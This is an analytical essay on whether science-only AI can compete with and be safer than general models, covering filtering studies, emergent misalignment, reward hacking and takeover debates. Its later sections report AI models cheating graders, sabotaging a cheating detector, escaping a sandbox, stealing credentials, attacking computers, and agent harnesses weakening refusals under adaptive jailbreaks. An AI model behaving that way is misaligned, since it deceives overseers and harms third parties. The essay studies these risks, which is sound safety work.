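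These comparisons were not a fair test of the two kinds of training data, because the largest general models were probably trained with far more compute. AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, which is small by current standards. Its main period of trial and error took 80,000 chip-days. Google rates that type of chip at roughly 918 trillion operations a second, so the total was at most about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The largest general models had probably passed 10^26 by 2025, at least 16 times as much. A successor to AlphaProof trained with that much compute might get much closer to their performance. The 2026 results show that general training works extremely well for mathematics, but they can't show how much worse a science-only model of the same size would have done.

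### What general training adds

One possible advantage of general models is transfer, where learning one subject helps with another. For example, the unit distance proof used advanced ideas from algebraic number theory to solve an elementary question about points and distances. Experts in that field knew the ideas well but hadn't expected them to apply to this question. A model trained on many subjects is well placed to find such connections.

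But both subjects are mathematics, so a STEM AI trained on the same papers might have made the same connection. Nothing in the proof obviously required knowledge from outside science and mathematics. The example is better evidence for training on a lot of mathematics than for training on everything.

General models already train on a great deal of mathematics. The documentation for OpenAI's two *gpt-oss* models describes trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. AlphaProof's 300 billion tokens would be a fraction of that. A company that trains a general model keeps the technical material a STEM AI would learn from and adds other text. Leaving out that other text would be an advantage in itself only if it did harm or were expensive to train on.

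Language also makes a model much easier to use. OpenAI could tell its agents in plain English which version of the Navier–Stokes problem to attack, and the agents that solved it exchanged 2.7 million messages. They could also look up earlier research and write programs to test their ideas. AlphaProof could only propose steps in Lean, so someone had to translate each question into Lean first. Kumar and Garrabrant had predicted this difficulty. By 2026 general models could do the translation themselves, so formal proof became a tool they could use rather than a separate kind of AI.

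Checkable answers may have mattered most, because they let a model learn from thousands of attempts at a problem without a person reading any of them. AlphaProof benefited from this early, and developers of general models adopted a similar approach. Hubert and colleagues cite OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as evidence that more reinforcement learning makes language models reason better. Since learning from exact scores also works on models trained on general internet text, it is a weaker argument for specialised systems than it once was.

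It is less clear how far the resulting skill extends. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability to solve the Riemann hypothesis doesn't generalise much beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding, so a model might master both and still struggle to plan a wedding. This would be mildly encouraging for STEM AI, because if mathematical ability is fairly separate from other abilities, a model may be able to acquire it without them. But general reading could still help a model learn mathematics, even if mathematics does little for its other abilities, and that would leave a STEM AI at a disadvantage.

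### Where narrow systems still win

Language models are badly suited to producing large amounts of numerical data. WeatherNext Cyclones describes the atmosphere with 84 variables at each of about a million points on a global grid, which comes to some 87 million numbers for a single moment. A 15-day forecast has 60 steps, so it contains more than five billion numbers. Forecasters want up to 1,000 forecasts for each storm. If a language model wrote them out as text, even at one token per number, just 25 would use as many tokens as OpenAI's agents used in solving Navier–Stokes.

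WeatherNext Cyclones produces a forecast in less than a minute on a single chip, and a small version of a related model runs on a free online service. Anima Anandkumar says her own weather models can run on a desktop computer, according to Hindustan Times' *Caltech's Anima Anandkumar says speed just part of AI's story in science* (2026). Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that the Navier–Stokes effort used millions of dollars' worth of computing. That may be a low price for a problem that had been open for 90 years, but no weather service could pay it several times a day.

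WeatherNext Cyclones is accurate, but Alet and colleagues compared it only with physics simulations and another specialised AI, not with a general model. It also still relies partly on physics-based forecasting, because each forecast starts from a reconstruction of the current atmosphere that a European forecasting centre makes by combining observations with its own simulation.

A more basic problem for Hubinger's question is that a general model doesn't need to beat a weather model at forecasting if it can run one. Google DeepMind has publicly released its weather forecasting code and trained models, and an agent that can write programs could presumably start a forecast, read the results and decide what to do about them. The same goes for a simulator of plasma or chips. A company with a general model can therefore get most of the benefits of narrow systems, while a company with only narrow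 systems would still need people to choose the questions and interpret the answers.

### The trouble with materials

The AI models that did so well in mathematics have so far made little progress in materials science. In November 2026 Discovered Materials, a San Francisco start-up that looks for new substances for advanced chips, offered $1 million in prizes for solutions to five open problems, which academics from several universities had helped choose. Before announcing the prizes, the company had AI agents based on the leading laboratories' models work on the problems, with internet access and other resources. The agents spent several days on each problem and made little headway, Tim Fernholz reports in *A YC startup is putting $1M behind 5 unsolved materials science problems*.

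Advaith Sridhar, one of the founders, blames the difficulty of stating the problems precisely. A mathematical claim has an exact definition, and a proof of it either works or doesn't, but many problems in materials science begin with an observation that researchers can't explain. Several explanations may fit, and choosing between them can take a new experiment. Without a quick and reliable check, a model can't learn from thousands of attempts as it can in mathematics, and it can't easily determine when it has finished.

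This explanation is plausible, but the trial doesn't establish it. The problems may be very hard, or a few days may not have been enough. Fernholz suggests that a newer model, or much more computing power, could still solve them. The company didn't report a specialised system doing any better, so the result doesn't support narrow training. Explaining materials also seems to be harder than finding them. Sridhar now expects to discover an industrially useful one in less than a year.

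Weak automated checks are arguably a bigger problem for a STEM AI than for a general model. If no program can score an explanation, the obvious substitute is an expert who judges whether it is convincing. Training on those judgements would teach the system what experts find convincing, which Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to avoid. A developer who refused to use such judgements would have to rely on experiments, which are slow and expensive but whose results don't depend on how an answer sounds.

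### Companies that add a laboratory

Periodic Labs is trying to overcome the shortage of checkable answers by running its own experiments. It launched in September 2025 with $300 million and a founding team of about 20. Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT, started it with Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led materials and chemistry research at Google DeepMind. They want to build an "AI scientist" that proposes hypotheses, runs simulations and tests its ideas in automated laboratories, Observer reported at the time. Early work included helping semiconductor makers remove heat from their chips.

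Periodic Labs seems to be building something much closer to a general model with a laboratory attached than to the STEM AI Hubinger proposed. The company has chosen the physical sciences partly because results there are easier to verify, and it has no plans for consumer products or artificial general intelligence. But its reason for building laboratories has nothing to do with keeping a system ignorant of people. Fedus complains that the internet is finite and wants data it doesn't contain, but he hasn't proposed discarding the internet data that already exists. The company was also training agents to help with research and engineering workflows, which would be awkward for a system that couldn't follow an engineer's instructions.

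Project Prometheus, another start-up, is harder to classify. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that it had $6.2 billion in funding and that Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, would run it jointly with the scientist Vik Bajaj. It planned to develop AI for engineering and manufacturing in areas such as computers, cars and spacecraft. A general model could do that work too, as in Kokotajlo's Skunkworks scenario. To meet Hubinger's definition, Prometheus would also have to filter its training data and inspect its models. Neither step is necessary for designing a better engine, and a company that wants its AI to work alongside engineers has good commercial reasons to skip both.

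### Is STEM AI training competitive now?

Mathematics was one of the technical subjects whose difficulty Hubinger couldn't judge in 2020, and it turned out to be much easier for AI than almost anyone expected. According to Understanding AI, forecasters with strong track records had given only a 10% chance that AI would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. This progress is less encouraging for STEM AI than it would have seemed in 2020, because general models became good at mathematics too. A developer no longer has to choose between a system that can prove theorems and one that can hold a conversation.

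A team that wanted only a theorem prover could perhaps still compete by training on code and mathematical writing, using Lean to score the results, and spending as much on computing as the largest companies do. Nobody has shown that a theorem prover must also be trained on the rest of the internet. But the team would be taking a considerable risk, because every major result of 2026 described here came from a model that probably was.

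The broad system Hubinger wanted, which would design new technology across many fields, looks less likely to keep pace. Physical data are scarce, explanations are hard to check, and people would have to turn each practical need into a technical problem before the system could start. These difficulties would probably erase a lead of a few months. The team would do better to train a general model instead of a STEM AI and let it use specialised simulators.

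General models might make a STEM AI cheaper to build. For AlphaProof's training, Gemini translated a million problems from ordinary language into formal statements that the prover could train on. Newer models could prepare far more material of this kind, in more sciences, and remove much of the information about people from it. A developer might then train a strong STEM AI on the result. But the developer would first need a very capable general model, so the STEM AI would come too late to avoid the dangers of building that model.

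## Can a capable model be kept ignorant of people?

A developer can keep a model almost entirely ignorant of people if none of its training data was written by people, as with a weather model. This is much harder for a model that has to read scientific papers and computer code, which contain traces of their authors throughout. Filtering can remove a narrow subject from a model's training surprisingly well, but people are a much broader subject. The cheapest way to make a science model is to train a general model further on science, which leaves the general model's knowledge of people largely intact.

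### Three ways to make a science model

The strictest method uses no human text. WeatherNext Cyclones learned from weather records, and AlphaZero learned from its own games. Human choices still affect such data, since people decided where to put weather stations and which proteins to measure first. But a model could hardly work out from a weather station's position what would convince an inspector. The drawback is that such a model can't read a paper or follow an instruction.

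A second method is to collect ordinary text and filter out the parts about people, though the model still learns whatever the filter misses. AlphaProof's starting material loosely resembled such filtered text. It was mostly technical, but programmers and mathematicians wrote it for other people to read.

The third method is fine-tuning, which means training a finished general model further on a chosen subject. Fine-tuning on science makes a model better at science without making it forget everything else. Only the first two methods could produce a STEM AI in Hubinger's sense.

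### Filtering out a dangerous subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to make language models that knew nothing about biological weapons. They filtered the training data in two stages. First, a program flagged documents containing at least two words from a list of suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents passed this stage. A small language model then judged whether the flagged documents were about dangerous biology. The filter used less than 1% as much computing as the training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, which made up 8.42% of the documents in the main training data and 9.36% in a final phase that used higher-quality text.

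The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter. They then gave the models a multiple-choice test on the biology behind such weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone and added a harder version in which the model rated each answer separately. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

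The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. The team trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the biology they had missed, over 10,000 steps, and filtering withstood this far better than earlier safeguards. Developers usually add those safeguards after the main training, and a few hundred more steps are often enough to undo them. One kind quickly stopped working even when the extra training used only Wikipedia text. However, retraining the filtered models took only 17 hours on two chips, and a determined group could train for much longer.

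Filtering caused no detectable loss on tests of other subjects, physical common sense or reading comprehension. But it couldn't stop a model from using facts that someone supplied later. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant summary. A different safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject, prevented this. No safeguard the team tried withstood retraining combined with a prompt that supplied the facts.

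Information about people would be much harder to remove from training data than information about pathogens. The word list for dangerous biology matched less than a tenth of the documents. A list that matched every mention of someone wanting, believing or deciding something would match most of the internet, and the rest would still be text that people wrote for other people.

The finding that filtering did no wider damage probably wouldn't hold either. One of the general tests asked models to continue everyday scenes, and another included questions on law, history and philosophy. A model that didn't know what people want should do badly at these. A STEM AI's developer wouldn't mind a poor history score, but might mind if the model also became much worse at understanding English.

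The models in the experiment were also small. Training each one took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. The largest training runs of 2025 used more than 4,000 times as much compute. A far more capable model might be better at working out what the filter had removed.

A developer might do better to filter out a narrower subject, such as how companies train, test and monitor AI systems. Like virology, this subject has its own vocabulary. A model that knew nothing about it would find it harder to plan around its overseers, but it could still learn from later prompts. An AI that helped engineers for months would see their emails and bug reports, and might learn a great deal about how they checked its work.

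### How people leak into technical data

A mathematics textbook contains very little explicit discussion of people, but it reveals a lot about its author and readers. A skipped step in a proof shows what the author expects readers to work out for themselves. Exercises that get harder through a chapter show what students find difficult. Code probably reveals more about people, because programmers leave comments that apologise for bad work, complain about other people's mistakes and warn colleagues not to touch something.

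Even if such material is a small share of the training data, there can be a lot of it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1% of AlphaProof's 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics revealed something about people. That would be 3 billion tokens, about ten times as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used when they tried to restore the missing biology.

A model may or may not use these traces. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) points out that training data don't determine a single solution. Two networks can perform equally well on the same data yet work differently inside and behave differently in a new situation. An inspector therefore can't tell what a model has learned just by reading its training data.

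Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a formula from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, that gives each possible solution a cost:

cost ≈ *nL* + *λ* log *n*

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *L* is the solution's average error, and *λ* measures how complex the solution is. Learning favours the solution with the lowest total. The first term grows faster with *n* than the second, so learning favours a more complex solution that predicts slightly better only when there is enough data.

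The formula helps explain how training could settle on a simple but misaligned solution. It also suggests when a science model might start to keep track of who wrote its training text. Suppose that doing so reduces the average error by 0.01 and adds 10 to *λ*. It becomes worthwhile when 0.01*n* is greater than 10 log *n*, at about 9,100 examples. These numbers are invented, and the formula describes an idealised kind of learning that real training only resembles. But if the formula is roughly right, training on more scientific text makes leakage worse, even if the share of information about people stays the same.

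*Deep Ignorance* can't show how much a science model would pick up in this way, because its tests were about dangerous biology. To test this directly, researchers could train a model on filtered science and check whether its internal activity revealed facts about authors, such as whether a student or a professor had written a proof. A developer who relied on a model's ignorance would need to repeat the test with each more capable model.

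Automatic scoring also leaks information about people. People write the tests that score a model's work, and they leave gaps where they are careless. A model trained on those scores can learn to find the gaps.

### What further training does to a general model

Fine-tuning avoids the difficulties of filtering because it isn't meant to keep the model ignorant. In a 2023 passage that O'Brien and colleagues quote, Jain and colleagues compare the usual effect of fine-tuning to a thin wrapper around a model's existing abilities. An ability can seem to be gone after fine-tuning, but a little more training brings it back.

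Inspectors can at least find out what subject a model was fine-tuned on. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, identified the subject with simple tools by comparing models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning. But this method shows only what the fine-tuning added, not how much the model already knew about people.

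Narrow training can also change a general model's behaviour on subjects the training did not cover. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the model gave malicious answers about 20% of the time. It advised a bored user to try expired medicines and chose Hitler as its favourite historical figure, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment". In a follow-up experiment, a model trained to use 19th-century bird names also began to express 19th-century views about women.

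The effect also occurs in models other than GPT-4o and with training data other than code. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes later experiments with Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, in which bad medical advice or risky financial advice had a similar effect. These models may still refuse a directly harmful request, so their safety training hasn't simply disappeared. The damage also varies from question to question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that a model's internal response to a question before narrow training could help predict how well it would behave on that question afterwards.

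Emergent misalignment seems to depend on a model's knowledge of people. The bird names contained nothing about women, so the model must have connected them with the kind of person who would use them. Similarly, code with hidden flaws suggests a malicious programmer, and the effect largely disappears if the user explains that the code is for a class on computer security. This is a point in favour of STEM AI, because a system that had never read about malicious people or Victorians couldn't imitate them.

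But good behaviour can spread in the same way, and a STEM AI would lose this benefit too. OpenAI added a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and fairness to a model's usual reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 independent tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on tests of cheating and deception. Presumably this works because the model already has some idea of what an honest person is like.

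The harmful examples in these experiments were insecure code and bad advice, so none of the results suggests that training a general model on sound physics or chemistry would make it malicious. A company that fine-tuned a model on careless or misleading scientific work would have more reason to worry, especially if the work looked deliberately deceptive.

### Does cheating in training spread?

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, studied its wider effects. Anthropic first trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then gave it reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also became willing to cooperate with malicious users. When asked to help with a tool for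 detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

Anthropic also found several remedies, including telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, which made the cheating less likely to spread into other bad behaviour. Attempts to reproduce the original result with open-weight models have produced plenty of cheating but little consistent evidence of wider misalignment.

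A larger experiment showed more clearly where the bad behaviour stops. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright, MacDiarmid and colleagues, including Hubinger (2026), trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus on 80 sets of tasks that they knew it could cheat on. In simulated security tests, the model escaped from its restricted environment, stole passwords and other credentials, and attacked outside companies' computers to get an answer key. It also gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Before the training, the model had never attempted an unauthorised attack.

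The model appeared well behaved when no grader was present. Qi and colleagues found no sign of it trying to preserve itself or sabotage research. Astral Codex Ten suggests the model may have treated cheating as an acceptable way to get through training, so it had no reason to see itself as a villain. This is only a guess, but it fits the earlier finding that an innocent explanation for writing insecure code prevents most of the harm.

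Developers can reduce cheating without removing human text. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan reported that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Models from several other companies cheated more than 10% of the time. Even a low rate can mean frequent cheating if a model does thousands of tasks a day.

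A STEM AI could learn to cheat too, because much of its training would rely on automatic scoring. The consequences would depend on its abilities and tools. AlphaProof could have cheated only by finding a mistake in Lean or in the statement of a problem. A broader system might know a lot about computers and networks, which are ordinary parts of engineering. It could perhaps break into a server without being able to deceive the person who ran it.

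### Science agents built on general models

A company can also leave a general model unchanged and give it scientific tools. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested whether such an agent was as safe as the model inside it. The study used four OpenAI models and five "harnesses", the instructions and software that let a model look up data or run chemistry programs. The researchers made 50 requests for ways to make chemicals more harmful, for example by increasing their toxicity.

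Some harnesses made GPT-5.2 much more likely to give harmful answers even to completely direct requests. On its own, the model gave a harmful answer at least once in three tries for 2% of these requests. The figure rose to 20% with ChemToolAgent, 24% with Biomni and 72% with DrugAgent. A fourth harness, STELLA, made no difference, and none of the five harnesses tested increased harmful answers to direct requests from the newest model, GPT-6-Luna.

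The results were worse under an adaptive attack, which rewords each request in light of the model's earlier replies:

| Model | Attack succeeded against the model alone | Attack succeeded against the five agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 36–76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 38–60% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 10% | 28–66% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 2% | 8–30% |

Lee and colleagues ran the adaptive attack only once for each combination because it was expensive. They also used GPT-5.5 to judge the answers, so some of the chemistry it rated harmful may not work. They don't know which part of a harness causes the problem. It could be the instructions, the extra information or the repeated calls to the model.

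These agents are close to what many science companies would want to build. They have all the knowledge of people that a STEM AI is meant to lack, and they may also lose some of the safety training intended to make that knowledge less dangerous.

### Would a narrower range of tasks help?

A science-only system would probably learn from a smaller range of tasks than a general model, which could affect its behaviour even if both had read the same text. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as reward-seeking. Redwood Research defines a reward-seeking motivation as one that favours whatever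 actions the model believes will lead to high reward.

A related paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), explains the spread of traits with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation is

change in a trait's average level = Cov(*w*, *s*)

where *s* is how strongly an answer shows the trait, *w* is the factor by which training makes that answer more or less likely, and Cov is their covariance, a measure of how much they rise and fall together. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers contain reasoning about the grader. If these answers happen to score well, training might make them 1.5 times as likely. Their share then rises to 15%, although nobody set out to reward reasoning about graders. If none of the answers contained such reasoning, the covariance would be zero and the trait couldn't spread.

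Another invented example shows why variety matters. Suppose a training run has enough compute to double a strategy's strength eight times. A trick that works in only one environment starts with a strength of 100, while reward-seeking starts at 1. With one environment, both double eight times and the trick stays 100 times stronger. If the same compute is spread over eight environments, each with its own trick, each trick doubles once and reaches 200. Reward-seeking doubles in all eight, so it reaches 256 and overtakes them all.

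*Physics of RL*, which studies a similar toy model, finds that even a very rare tendency towards reward-seeking can become dominant if training is varied enough. This depends on lessons from one environment carrying over to others. Readers of *Physics of RL* point out in comments that useful skills such as arithmetic also carry over well, so variety favours them too.

The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that later versions of OpenAI's o3, from a single training run, sided more with what they believed their grader wanted than earlier versions did. The blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on the open model Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 is a different model with different training, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but the effect may not be universal.

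If the prediction is right, developers have a reason to train on fewer kinds of task, whether or not the tasks are scientific. AlphaProof worked on millions of problems, but Lean checked them all. Satisfying Lean is almost the same as proving the theorem, so AlphaProof would have gained very little from reward-seeking. The STEM AI that Hubinger wanted would train on much more varied tasks. It might learn from hundreds of simulators and automatic tests, each with its own flaws, and looking for those flaws could increase its reward in all of them.

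Narrow training isn't automatically safe either. If the local trick in the example were a way to cheat, training in one environment would strengthen it far more than training in eight. The model would then cheat very reliably at one thing, though it might not cheat at anything else.

The effects of reinforcement learning also depend on the model it starts from. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates how traits that are common at the start of reinforcement learning can get a growing advantage. A general model has read about exams, graders and cheating, so it may start with a stronger tendency towards reward-seeking than a model that has read only equations. If it has also had years' worth of varied reinforcement learning, a final round of training on chemistry may come too late to help.

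## Is an AI that only does science safe?

An AI that only does science could still be dangerous in two ways. It might turn its skill against its owners, because designing an experiment and plotting to take control may draw on similar abilities. Or it might obey its owners perfectly and help them build a weapon. Researchers disagree about how closely scientific ability is connected to the ability to take control, and results from 2026 give some support to both sides. The danger from an obedient system is less controversial, and leaving information about people out of the training data does not reduce it.

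### Einstein and the conqueror

In September 2021 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued about this for several hours in an online chat. They agreed that an extremely capable AI would be very hard to align, but disagreed about how much useful science an AI could do before becoming that capable.

Ngo argued that natural selection has had almost no time to make human brains good at science, but a very long time to make them good at surviving in a harsh world and winning power within a group. Ngo concluded that an AI as good at science as Einstein should be significantly easier to build than one as good at taking over the world. Developers could then use the scientific AI, perhaps for alignment research, before anyone had built the other kind.

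He also thought that some of people's drive comes from a limit on what genes can carry. Parents can't pass on their knowledge genetically, so each child has to learn about the world from scratch, and this favours people who cope well with new tasks. A neural network doesn't face the same limit, and developers can train it on mathematics problems instead of making it struggle to survive.

Yudkowsky agreed that Ngo's claim was broadly true, but replied that people who don't know what science and conquest have in common will overestimate how different they are. He compared a scientific AI to a system that learns to drive red cars. It may never have driven a blue car, but it will drive one perfectly well if anything applies its skill to that task. He said that people prove theorems with the same ways of thinking they use to make stone tools and deal with one another, and that a system that learned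 to prove theorems might be able to apply its thinking to those other tasks.

Ngo pointed out that ignorance can also mislead in the opposite direction, because people who don't know how two abilities work can easily assume that the abilities belong together just because humans have both. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears might expect any mind that could see to hear as well. Everyone knows that a car's paint has no effect on how it drives, so the comparison with cars does little to settle whether the difference between science and conquest is that superficial.

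### Why experiments are riskier than theorems

Yudkowsky made a partial exception for mathematics. If a computer-checkable proof of one theorem, slightly too hard for people, would somehow save the world, he thought developers could plausibly get it. They could build a fairly shallow system that had memorised a huge number of proof patterns through self-play, guided by a search program like AlphaZero's. Such a system might prove theorems better than any person without pursuing goals in the outside world. AlphaProof later used much the same design, and its searches stayed inside the proof assistant Lean.

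He thought the rest of science was much more difficult. A person often has to judge the answer, because no program can check it. The system also has to form hypotheses about the real world, so it needs some model of that world. To design an experiment, it must search for an action whose result depends on which hypothesis is true. Choosing actions for their consequences is a large part of science, and seizing power also requires it.

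A system could avoid some of this by working only on data that other people had collected, such as results from a particle collider. Yudkowsky thought this would be more dangerous than mathematics but perhaps less dangerous than running experiments. He couldn't see how such a limited system would stop somebody else from building a dangerous AI, and he raised the same objection to every restriction Ngo suggested. He would gladly build something as limited and safe as a rock if it could save the world.

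Ngo thought an AI could have some ability to plan in the real world without having a lot. For example, developers might train a system on experiments that last a few hours or days. It could be excellent at understanding the results but forget what it was doing if it ran for a month, because nobody had trained it to remember for that long.

Yudkowsky saw limits on memory as a sensible precaution that wouldn't make the system safe. He recalled that the language model Transformer-XL was trained on passages of about 380 tokens but could then handle about 4,000. An AI scientist trained to work for a day might similarly manage ten days. Commercial developers have in any case been trying to make agents work for longer. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 500,000-line program that AI helped rewrite in another programming language in under two weeks.

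### Can a plan be dangerous if nobody wants anything?

Ngo also proposed separating planning from acting. An AI could write its plans down for people to read. Or it could plan only for imaginary situations, in which case it might be very good at working out how to reach goals without pursuing any itself.

Yudkowsky granted that a planner for imaginary situations would be noticeably less dangerous. But training might not produce a system whose goals concerned only imaginary situations, and a plan that would harm the operators in an imaginary situation might also harm the real operators who read it. Someone could also make the planner dangerous without modifying it, by describing the actual world to it and asking what to do.

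He thought the danger lay in the search for a plan that works. He imagined, for example, a time machine that outputs whatever actions will lead to the most paperclips. It has no desires or personality, but some of its outputs would still kill its operators, because they might otherwise interfere with the paperclips. Having a person read and carry out the plan wouldn't help much if they couldn't see what it would lead to.

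This objection is strong against asking an AI for an ambitious real-world plan, but weaker against having one design a bridge inside a simulation. If the simulation contains only steel, wind and traffic, manipulating the engineers can't raise a plan's score. This protection weakens as the task widens to include winning approval for the bridge, buying the steel and finishing on time.

### Bensinger's "STEM-level AGI"

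Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, set out a more formal argument in 2023 in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*. It concerns "STEM-level AGI", an AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences at least as well as people do. This is very different from a STEM AI, because Bensinger defines it by what it can do, regardless of what it has learned from, and expects it to be good at other things too.

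He expects STEM-level AGI to pursue goals by default. With almost any goal, it would have the same reasons to resist people as Hubinger's perfect maximiser, and it might even have reason to get rid of them. He also expects that developers won't know how to make the system value human survival, and that they will soon make it powerful enough to act on its goals. He thinks early STEM-level AGI will very probably kill everyone unless there is first a breakthrough in alignment or global coordination, which he considers very unlikely.

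The step most relevant to a science-only system is the claim that doing hard science produces goals. A scientist can waste a lifetime on side issues, so a system that makes discoveries efficiently must choose very carefully what to think about. Bensinger argues that if an AI is strategic about its own thinking, it will be much harder to stop it from being strategic about the outside world. He also cites evolution as evidence, since natural selection rewarded things like avoiding poisonous berries and finding powerful allies, and this produced general, goal-seeking minds that later proved good at science.

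Ngo and Bensinger draw opposite conclusions from human evolution. Ngo thinks people's ambitions came from the environment they evolved in, so a different kind of training could avoid producing them. Bensinger thinks goals are a simple and natural way to solve hard problems, so training would probably produce them again. Human evolution isn't enough evidence to settle the disagreement, because it happened only once and produced both the ambition and the ability.

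AlphaProof is weak evidence against Bensinger's claim. It is highly selective about which proof steps to explore, and this hasn't made it strategic about anything else. But it falls far short of his threshold, since it can't reason about physics or chemistry. If being strategic about its own reasoning does lead a system to act strategically in the world, the system probably has to be much broader than AlphaProof.

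It is also unclear why science should differ from other difficult work in this respect. Running an experiment, like cooking a complicated meal, requires planning, keeping track of several things at once and recovering from mistakes. If long and difficult tasks encourage a system to pursue goals, both should do so. Removing novels and gossip from the training data would then leave the cause in place.

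### What the results of 2026 can settle

In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky came closer to a testable prediction. Ngo expected AI to become better at scientific research than people of low ability before it had general intelligence. He thought it would be a strange coincidence if narrow systems then got stuck in the fairly small gap between those people and Einstein. Yudkowsky suspected they would get stuck below both. He regarded GPT-3 as a machine for rearranging sentences, and thought an AI might even hold its own against an economics professor by repeating points it had read, without being able to do any science.

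In 2026, general models passed his test in mathematics by finding proofs that nobody had written before. Either these models have acquired a good deal of general intelligence, or mathematical discovery needs less of it than Yudkowsky thought. Ngo can also point out that AI reached the highest level in a major science before any AI came close to taking over the world.

But Genewein and colleagues also report an AI effort that found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted repairs for them. Each flaw could let someone with limited access to a computer gain much more. AI's skill at breaking into computers therefore developed alongside its skill at proving theorems, as the comparison with red and blue cars would suggest.

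Models may have become good at both mathematics and programming only because companies taught them both. The companies trained them on huge amounts of code and had good commercial reasons to make them excellent programmers. A fair test would train a system only in mathematics until it matched the best general models in that subject, then measure how quickly it could learn to break into computers. Without such a system, Ngo's scientist remains possible but untested.

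### Scientist AI

Another approach is to let an AI learn about people but give it no goals. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and his colleagues proposed this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world and answer questions without acting in it. That same year, Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

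A Scientist AI would generate many theories that might explain the available data and estimate how probable each one is. To answer a question, it would combine the theories' predictions, giving more weight to the more probable theories:

chance of an answer = sum over all theories of (chance of the answer if the theory is true × chance that the theory is true)

Suppose engineers ask whether a new coating will crack in the cold. One theory has a 70% chance of being true and implies a 10% chance of cracking. The only other theory has a 30% chance of being true and implies an 80% chance. The combined chance of cracking is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 31%. A system that used only the more probable theory would answer 10%, which might be a serious mistake.

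Bengio and colleagues would also use a Scientist AI as a guard. An ordinary agent would propose an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause harm, and a simple rule would block the action if that chance was too high.

The hope is that truth alone would determine its answers. An agent chooses what to say partly for the effect it will have, so its answer may depend on what the listener is going to do. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no such reason to shade a forecast. (This gets harder when the forecast itself affects the outcome, as when a prediction that a bank will fail makes customers withdraw their money.)

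Critics doubt that the line between answering and acting is this clear. A classifier that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone connects it to a board and always plays its highest-rated move. Similarly, a laboratory could ask a Scientist AI which experiment is most likely to succeed, run that experiment automatically, return the result and ask again. The whole arrangement would then pursue a goal, even if no single answer was aimed at one. The owner could at least choose whether to build this loop, but wouldn't have that choice with a system that already has its own goals. A very capable Scientist AI might also form theories about itself, since it would be part of the world it was trying to explain.

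### Why tools tend to become agents

Even a safe Scientist AI would have to compete with agents. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tool AIs, which give advice and leave the decisions to people, would lose to agent AIs, which make decisions themselves. An agent's obvious advantage is speed, because it doesn't have to wait for a person to read its advice.

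Branwen also thought that agents would be better at thinking. An agent can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run next and how long to spend on each part of a problem. These choices are all actions, and a system that learns to make them well gets more out of the same compute. A developer who ruled them out might need a larger system to reach the same ability, and that system could bring new risks.

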